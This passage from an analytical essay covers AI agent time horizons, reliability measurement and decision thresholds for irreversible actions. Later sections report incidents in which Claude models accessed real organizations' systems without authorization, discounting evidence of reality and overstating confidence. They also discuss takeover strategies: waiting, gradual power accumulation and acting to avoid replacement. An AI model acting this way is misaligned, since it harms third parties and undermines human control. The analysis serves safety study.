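The hazard can fall over time even if agents don't become more careful as they work. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are much riskier than others, the agent fails most of the risky tasks early, and the runs that last longest are mainly on tasks it finds easy. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then about 4.4 hours and its 80% horizon is about 43 minutes, or 16% of the 50% horizon. That is almost the same proportion as in the adjusted figures for Opus 4.6.

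METR's repeated runs support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. If METR's curve were accurate and runs were independent, all runs would have had the same outcome in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, mostly because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. The actual figure was 83%.

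On tasks near its horizon, then, GPT-5 was between an agent that always solves the same tasks and one that is equally likely to solve each one. If we treat its middle third of tasks as coin flips, we can easily work out the effect of a second try.

| | GPT-5's pattern | A 50% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a second try, after succeeding once | 83% | 50% |
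| Success on a second try, after failing once | 17% | 50% |
| At least one success in six (pass@6) | 66% | 98% |
| Six successes in six (pass^6) | 34% | 2% |

The result of one run is therefore quite a good predictor of the next run at the same task. If GPT-5 succeeded in a rehearsal on a faithful copy of a task, confidence that it would succeed on the real one would rise from 50% to 83%. Retrying after a failure would help much less than it would if the tries were independent, because most failures happen on tasks the model can't do at all. Harness rules that restart or check a run can fix failures in the middle third of tasks, but for the bottom third the model needs a different approach or more training.

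Before the first run, nobody knows which third an unfamiliar task belongs to, so the estimate stays at 50% unless the agent's confidence is well calibrated.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how coding agents do on the company's own research, where employees delegate tasks that were not prepared for a benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

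The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The success rate dropped by 11 points between the two length bands. The kind of job is therefore a better guide than its length when deciding whether to delegate it.

The second band covers tasks twice as long as the first, which allows another test of the constant-hazard model, and success again fell less with length than that model predicts. Under a constant hazard, October's success rate would have fallen from 46% in the first band to about 21% (the square of 46%) in the second, but it fell only to 35%. March's would have fallen from 23% to about 5%, but it fell only to 13%.

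Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models have far shorter horizons on real work than the famous charts suggest. Naam extends METR's results with scores from Epoch's index of benchmarks and estimates that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. This is 133 times the horizon for internal work at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

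OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. A logistic curve through the middle of each band gives the following horizons.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 51 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the table supports Naam's point that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. On this curve, it grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. But the 80% figures are extrapolated to task lengths well below the shortest in the two bands. A constant hazard fitted to the October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes from the first band and 70 from the second. Both are much longer than Naam's figure but far shorter than a working day.

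Naam's source for Google is the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also describes limited automation. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and says that people remain involved even where agents have taken over some components.

Naam's ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation for the best models of the time. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is between four and seven hours. That is about 20 to 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Naam's own comparison for matching models also gives a ratio of 33.

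Unsteady performance is not the main reason for that gap. Even at 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 2.2 hours, roughly 18 times shorter than a working week. Most of the difference must come from the tasks or from how each organization measures success.

Much of the difference between METR's and OpenAI's results could come from how tasks are selected. METR chooses tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring, whereas an OpenAI researcher's request may depend on past conversations or knowledge of the codebase. OpenAI's success rates will also understate progress if staff delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate what agents can do if staff keep back the jobs they expect to go wrong. Human completion times may differ too, since a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could take one of METR's newcomers a day.

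OpenAI and METR also measure success slightly differently. OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without intervention, but people intervene for reasons other than failure, such as a change of plan. In METR's tests, nobody can intervene.

Naam also responds to the objections that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. The last objection matters most at high success rates. If 15% of the tasks in each band were impossible to finish without more information, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Leaving out those impossible tasks would raise OpenAI's October horizons, on the logistic curve, from 2.2 to 3.5 hours at 50% and from about 16 to 34 minutes at 80%. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

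Even with this allowance, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably under about an hour. An agent still can't tell in advance which requests are impossible, and an employer who delegates real work has to deal with the failures whatever their cause. METR's curve is the better guide to what agents can do when the job is fully specified, while OpenAI's rates are closer to what happens when a busy colleague writes the request.

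### Why 99% is so hard to measure

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete $n$ independent tasks without a failure with probability $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable at a given length therefore requires about 300 tasks of that length with no failures, or about 470 if one failure is allowed.

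A good agent could easily fail such a test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure.

METR's suite is far too small for this. Even a perfect score on its 31 tasks of eight hours or more would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent is at least 91% reliable on such work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing them on 300 eight-hour tasks would take about 9,600 hours. Timing them on 300 week-long tasks would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work for one person.

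Running a smaller set of tasks more often is cheaper but doesn't replace a large set of tasks. If runs of the same task agreed as often as GPT-5's did near its horizon, six runs at each of 50 tasks would provide only about as much evidence as 70 independent tasks, because the later runs would mostly repeat the result of the first. The tasks also need to be diverse, since passing 300 variations of one database migration shows only that an agent can do that migration.

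Small samples leave wide uncertainty about an agent's success rate, even when it performs poorly. On ResearchGym, which tests agents on AI research, an agent succeeded in one of 15 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.2% to 32%.

At 99% reliability, the quality of the tasks matters as much as their number. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program or a missing file, a perfect agent will score 99%, and an agent with a real failure rate of 1% will score about 98%. METR cites research suggesting that people also fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

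Extrapolating from the success rates that METR can measure does not reliably show how long a task a model can do almost without fail, because the result depends heavily on the curve used. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 12 hours imply a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's standard logistic curve implies about 20 seconds, and its Weibull curve implies less than ten seconds. All three curves imply that the model can do about half of all tasks that take a person 11 or 12 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 80. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, but even if it is right, the growth rate does not show which 99% estimate is correct.

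## Acting when a mistake cannot be undone

Even if nobody can measure a 99% horizon, people have to decide whether to let an agent act. The success rate needed to justify an irreversible action can be far below or far above 99%, depending on what the action could gain and what it could destroy.

### How sure an agent needs to be

Let $p$ be the chance that an action succeeds, $G$ the gain if it does and $L$ the loss if it fails. If doing nothing is worth zero, acting is better on average when

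$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a failed database migration would cost a company as much as a successful one would save, the company should go ahead whenever the chance of success is above 50%. If a failure would cost 19 times as much as a success would save, the chance has to be above 95%.

Doing nothing is rarely worth exactly zero. If it is worth $W$, the threshold becomes $(L+W)/(G+L)$. If the company could run the same migration next week with better information, $W$ is positive and the threshold rises. If the old database is certain to fail tonight and cause the same loss as a failed migration, $W$ equals $-L$ and the threshold falls to zero, so the company should try the migration however unlikely it is to succeed.

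Often an agent can also ask someone who knows for certain whether the action would succeed. Suppose asking reduces the value of the outcome by $c$, and the agent then acts only if the answer is yes. Asking is worth $pG - c$ on average, which is better than acting at once if $c$ is less than $(1-p)L$ and better than doing nothing if $c$ is less than $pG$. The table gives the best choice for each chance of success when $c$ is a tenth of the gain $G$.

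| | Do nothing | Ask first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss equal to the gain | below 10% | 10% to 90% | above 90% |
| Loss 19 times the gain | below 10% | 10% to 99.5% | above 99.5% |

With the larger loss, an agent that is 96% sure should act only when it can't ask.

### Why self-knowledge matters as much as skill

The threshold is useful only if the agent's estimate of $p$ is about right. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the loss from failing at one is 19 times the gain from succeeding. Agent A from the earlier comparison always solves the same six, and agent B has a 60% chance at each.

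| Agent | What it believes | Tasks it attempts | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows which six it can solve | 6 | gains $6G$ |
| B | It has a 60% chance at each | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | It will solve every task | 10 | loses $70G$ |
| An agent that solves nine of the ten | It will solve every task | 10 | loses $10G$ |

The agent that solves nine tasks is much more skilled than A, but it loses more from its one failure than it gains from its nine successes. B is perfectly calibrated, which helps it avoid harmful mistakes, but it gains nothing because it can't tell which of its attempts are likely to succeed.

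Researchers call that last ability discrimination. They usually measure it as the probability that an agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. B scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while A scores 1 if it gives higher estimates to the six tasks it can solve than to the others.

### What agents know about their own chances

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues recount in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Predicting whether an hour of editing files and running commands will succeed is harder, because the outcome depends on things the agent has not yet seen.

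Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most had some ability to tell the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, but among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart.

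The researchers then offered each model nine work contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. An accepted contract paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, so it was worth accepting only if the model's chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew its own abilities perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt, the model learned the result.

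Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It barely improved at recognizing which tasks it could do, but it already had some ability to do this and had not benefited from it while accepting almost every contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and earned roughly nothing. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after failing about half the time.

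Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were close to rational given the models' own estimates. So the models applied something like the threshold correctly, but to values of $p$ that were too high. These tests excluded extended reasoning because it could have let a model solve the task before giving its estimate.

In a third experiment, ten models repaired bugs in real software and re-estimated their chance of success after each action. Only four were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling apart the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

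Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder programming tasks, which take an agent up to about 15 minutes each. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the finished work | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
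| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. If it had acted on those estimates when a failure lost 19 times as much as a success gained, its average loss per task would have been about 14.6 times the gain from a success.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, although they had less information. The differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but one case suggests how they could arise. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, a model estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After reading the finished code, which looked plausible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

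Confidence fell during the attempts, with Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so they would have been a poor guide to when to stop. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in Claude models. The tasks differed, and a separate copy judging another agent's half-finished work may be more critical than an agent judging its own.

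Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered its confidence. This also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell good work from bad, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for both. Rescaling that model's estimates to fit past results would have calibrated them far better, but this requires a record of how similar attempts turned out, which nobody has for a truly novel task.

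A second opinion from another model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the work would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may assess themselves more accurately. But Hong found that recent models preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that the problem remains. Training can reduce it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent to predict, at each step, whether its current attempt will succeed. GRPO already runs the agent several times on each task, which provides the results needed to score these predictions without extra runs. After this training, a weak agent's confidence was a reliable early sign of whether an attempt would succeed across several environments.

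This is encouraging, but the agent learns to judge its chances of success by rehearsing, just as it learns the tasks. It would need to recognize when it is likely to fail at kinds of task it had never failed at before. An agent that could do this would be much safer to trust with an action it can attempt only once, even if it were no better at the action itself.

### Making the real action less of a first try

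An agent that falls short of the threshold can sometimes raise its chances with a test. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success and needs 95%. If a test passes every plan that would work and catches a share $r$ of those that would fail, a plan that passes succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

A test that catches nine tenths of failures raises the chance of success to about 98%. But if half of all failures come from things the test can't reproduce, the share it catches, $r$, cannot exceed 0.5, and the chance of success is at most 89%, however well the test detects the other failures.

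Rehearsing on a copy catches errors in the commands and data that the copy includes. It misses errors in the connection to the real system, as the wiped project database shows, and problems that take longer than the rehearsal to develop. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes an example of the second kind, the loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe in 1993. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors slowly leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded in the fuel lines shortly before the probe reached orbit. A shorter test on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

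Simulators leave out more, because someone has to specify how the world works. Even a small error can matter a great deal when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 plans in a simulator, and only two would work in reality. If the simulator passes those two and wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 12 plans will pass, and about ten of those will fail in reality.

People's reactions are probably the hardest thing to simulate. A company can rehearse a public announcement with a language model playing its customers, but it will only hear the objections the model can generate. If the same model wrote the announcement, it will probably miss the same problems in both roles. Real customers also talk to each other, read the news and change their minds once they see how others react. Rehearsing with real people is more informative, but they may tell others and make the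 news public early.

A reversible probe tests the real system instead of a copy. The safest probes only inspect the system, for example by checking a folder's permissions before writing to it. Others make a small change, such as sending one dollar to a new account before sending the rest. If the dollar arrives, the account number is right, but the recipient may still be dishonest with large sums, or the bank may block a large payment. A probe is only reversible if nobody else acts on it. If a shop tries a higher price on a few customers and a competitor notices, the competitor can still use that information after the shop restores the old price.

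Splitting an action into stages limits the loss if a fault shows up early. Suppose a payment could lose 19 times what it could gain, but the agent can send it in ten equal parts. If any fault would show up after the first part, the agent can lose at most 1.9 times the gain, and the probability of success it needs to break even falls from 95% to about 66%. If the fault would show up only after the last part, the agent still needs 95%. An easy first stage can also give false confidence, as when Claude Opus 4.7 finished the opening level of a game while misunderstanding its rules.

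Acting in stages also helps only if the agent can still stop or repair things after each stage. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct faults after it reached Mars. In 1982, as Yudkowsky recounts, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. One reader objected that better checks on Earth should have caught this error, whereas engineers could have discovered some other faults only by flying the mission. That distinction is fair, and it is a reason to rehearse whatever one can. An agent should also take particular care with any action that could damage its means of recovery, such as deleting backups or changing who has access.

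### Mistaking the real world for a rehearsal

An agent also has to know whether it is practicing or acting for real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

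The models misjudged this in different ways. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but that may have been luck, because the model carried on in most of Anthropic's re-runs from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and rarely questioned that assumption.

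Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed some of that evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not been working on the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This suggests that Mythos 5 could understand the evidence but discounted it while it had a reason to continue.

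In such a case, a model should be more than fairly sure that it is in a simulation before it continues. If the harm to a real system would be 19 times the value of finishing the exercise, a model that is 90% sure should still stop, because continuing would lose, on average, as much as the exercise is worth.

A better estimate might not have stopped Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, as distinct from biased reasoning. In terms of the threshold, biased reasoning inflates $p$ and recklessness gives too little weight to $L$, so better calibration would correct only the biased reasoning.

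There is some doubt about what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to think their targets were simulated, but now says it relied too heavily on what they wrote. Its examination of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggests that the model's written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If so, an agent can overstate its confidence because doing so excuses its actions.

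Such incidents seem to be rare. The four involved seven runs, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. But its tests before release had not revealed the problem, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with an exercise that had no permitted solution, a combination that was new to both the testers and the models.

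Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for the real world. A safe test may not show how a model behaves when it knows the harm would be real.

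### The first critical try

The same difficulty is central to Yudkowsky's well-known argument about AI catastrophe. He argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Aligning it means giving it goals that are safe for people. At some point, AIs will be able to kill everyone if they choose to, and if they are misaligned at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. People can only experiment safely on AIs without that ability, so whatever they learn about alignment has to carry over to conditions in which they have never tested it.

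Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you make your co-worker Bob mock dictator of your town to find out whether he would be a good dictator. He may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so the test tells you little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that tries to seize power only when it can succeed would behave well in every test it recognizes as a test. Researchers could try to fool it with a false opportunity, but an AI they can fool differs in an important way from one they can't.

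In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith accepts parts of this argument but separates it from the weaker point that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since someone who drinks poison can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. A critical try is dangerous when it has a substantial chance of failure. Carlsmith also points out that the first moon landing succeeded, after NASA had practised in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach it what it needed.

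The disagreement is therefore over how similar weaker AIs are to the ones that could take over. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs but thinks they won't learn enough, because NASA lost the Mars Observer despite understanding physics far better than anyone understands AI. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Marks agrees that there will be critical tries but expects preparation with weaker AIs to substantially improve the odds of success. This preparation could include studying the weaker systems, using them for safety work and making society harder to attack. Neither has a measurement that would settle the matter, and examples from spaceflight can't settle it either, since one can choose missions that failed or missions that succeeded.

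People might also avoid such a critical try. Carlsmith thinks they should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. This could be feasible if power and good defences are spread widely enough. Preventing several AIs from taking over together is harder, because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others. Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have AIs police each other would itself have to work the first time.

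### An AI's first try at taking over

One reader of *Irretrievability* argued to Yudkowsky that if untested plans tend to fail when people have only one try, an AI's first attempt to seize power will probably fail too. Otherwise, the reader said, there should be some reason why having only one try is a problem for people but not for the AI.

*The first AGI will be a buggy mess* makes the case in more detail in the discussion of the post. An AI's developers correct its mistakes mainly in the work they built it for. Taking over the world would require many other abilities, and no training data exists for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. It compares the task to driving a car, where rare events kept causing trouble for years, and not to Go, where a program could practise against itself at great speed. An early AI would therefore make mistakes, and people who caught one would be alert to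 the next. *The bullseye framework* adds that an AI could be brilliant in one field and foolish in another, as the chess champion Bobby Fischer was.

Ordinary training may give an AI practice in much of what it would need for a takeover, because developers want agents that can plan, persuade people, operate machines and find security flaws. The AI could combine these skills without having practised a takeover, much as AI systems have solved open mathematical problems after practising on others. But mathematicians could check those solutions before relying on them. An AI would have no equally reliable way to check how governments and armies would respond, and testing their reactions could reveal its plan.

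An AI considering a takeover also faces an irreversible decision, and it could wait. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. If its chances improve with time, waiting is valuable, and the AI would need a better chance of success to justify acting now. Clumsy early attempts would then be less likely, so people would get fewer warnings.

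Waiting is less attractive to an AI that expects its developers to replace it. If it would lose as much by being replaced as by being caught, $W$ equals $-L$, and even a small chance of success is worth taking. An overconfident AI might also act too early. Barkan and colleagues think that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several risks of this kind, but that this knowledge could improve quickly. Better calibration would therefore make a hostile agent more dangerous, even though it would also make agents safer for ordinary irreversible work.

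An AI might avoid the need for a single decisive attempt by earning money, winning people's trust and taking over useful functions over many years, using familiar and mostly legal steps that it could practise and correct. Carlsmith describes a related possibility, that many AIs each seek power separately, without a common plan, until people have lost control. Small steps reduce the AI's risk for the same reason that making a payment in stages reduces its risk. They also give people more time to notice and respond, which is why Carlsmith thinks people could avert a slow loss of control more easily than a sudden one.

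The consequences of failure are also unequal. People may survive a failed takeover, but other AIs could try again. If 20 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from each one, and the AIs might too.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, arguing that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, so any warning would come from a much weaker AI. This is true by definition for an AI that is certain to win, but it doesn't show that an AI would be that capable before it first tried. Current agents often fail at unfamiliar work, but they are not superintelligent, so their failures are weak evidence either way.

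Someone who expects an AI's skills to carry over to new conditions, but not its good motives, needs a reason for treating them differently. One possible reason is that an AI may notice when its plan starts to go wrong and change it, as a coding agent does when a test fails. An AI with the wrong goals gets no such signal that its goals are wrong, because a successful takeover is not a mistake by its own standards. But such feedback helps only while the AI can still change course, and it may not have time to do so once people discover a takeover attempt.
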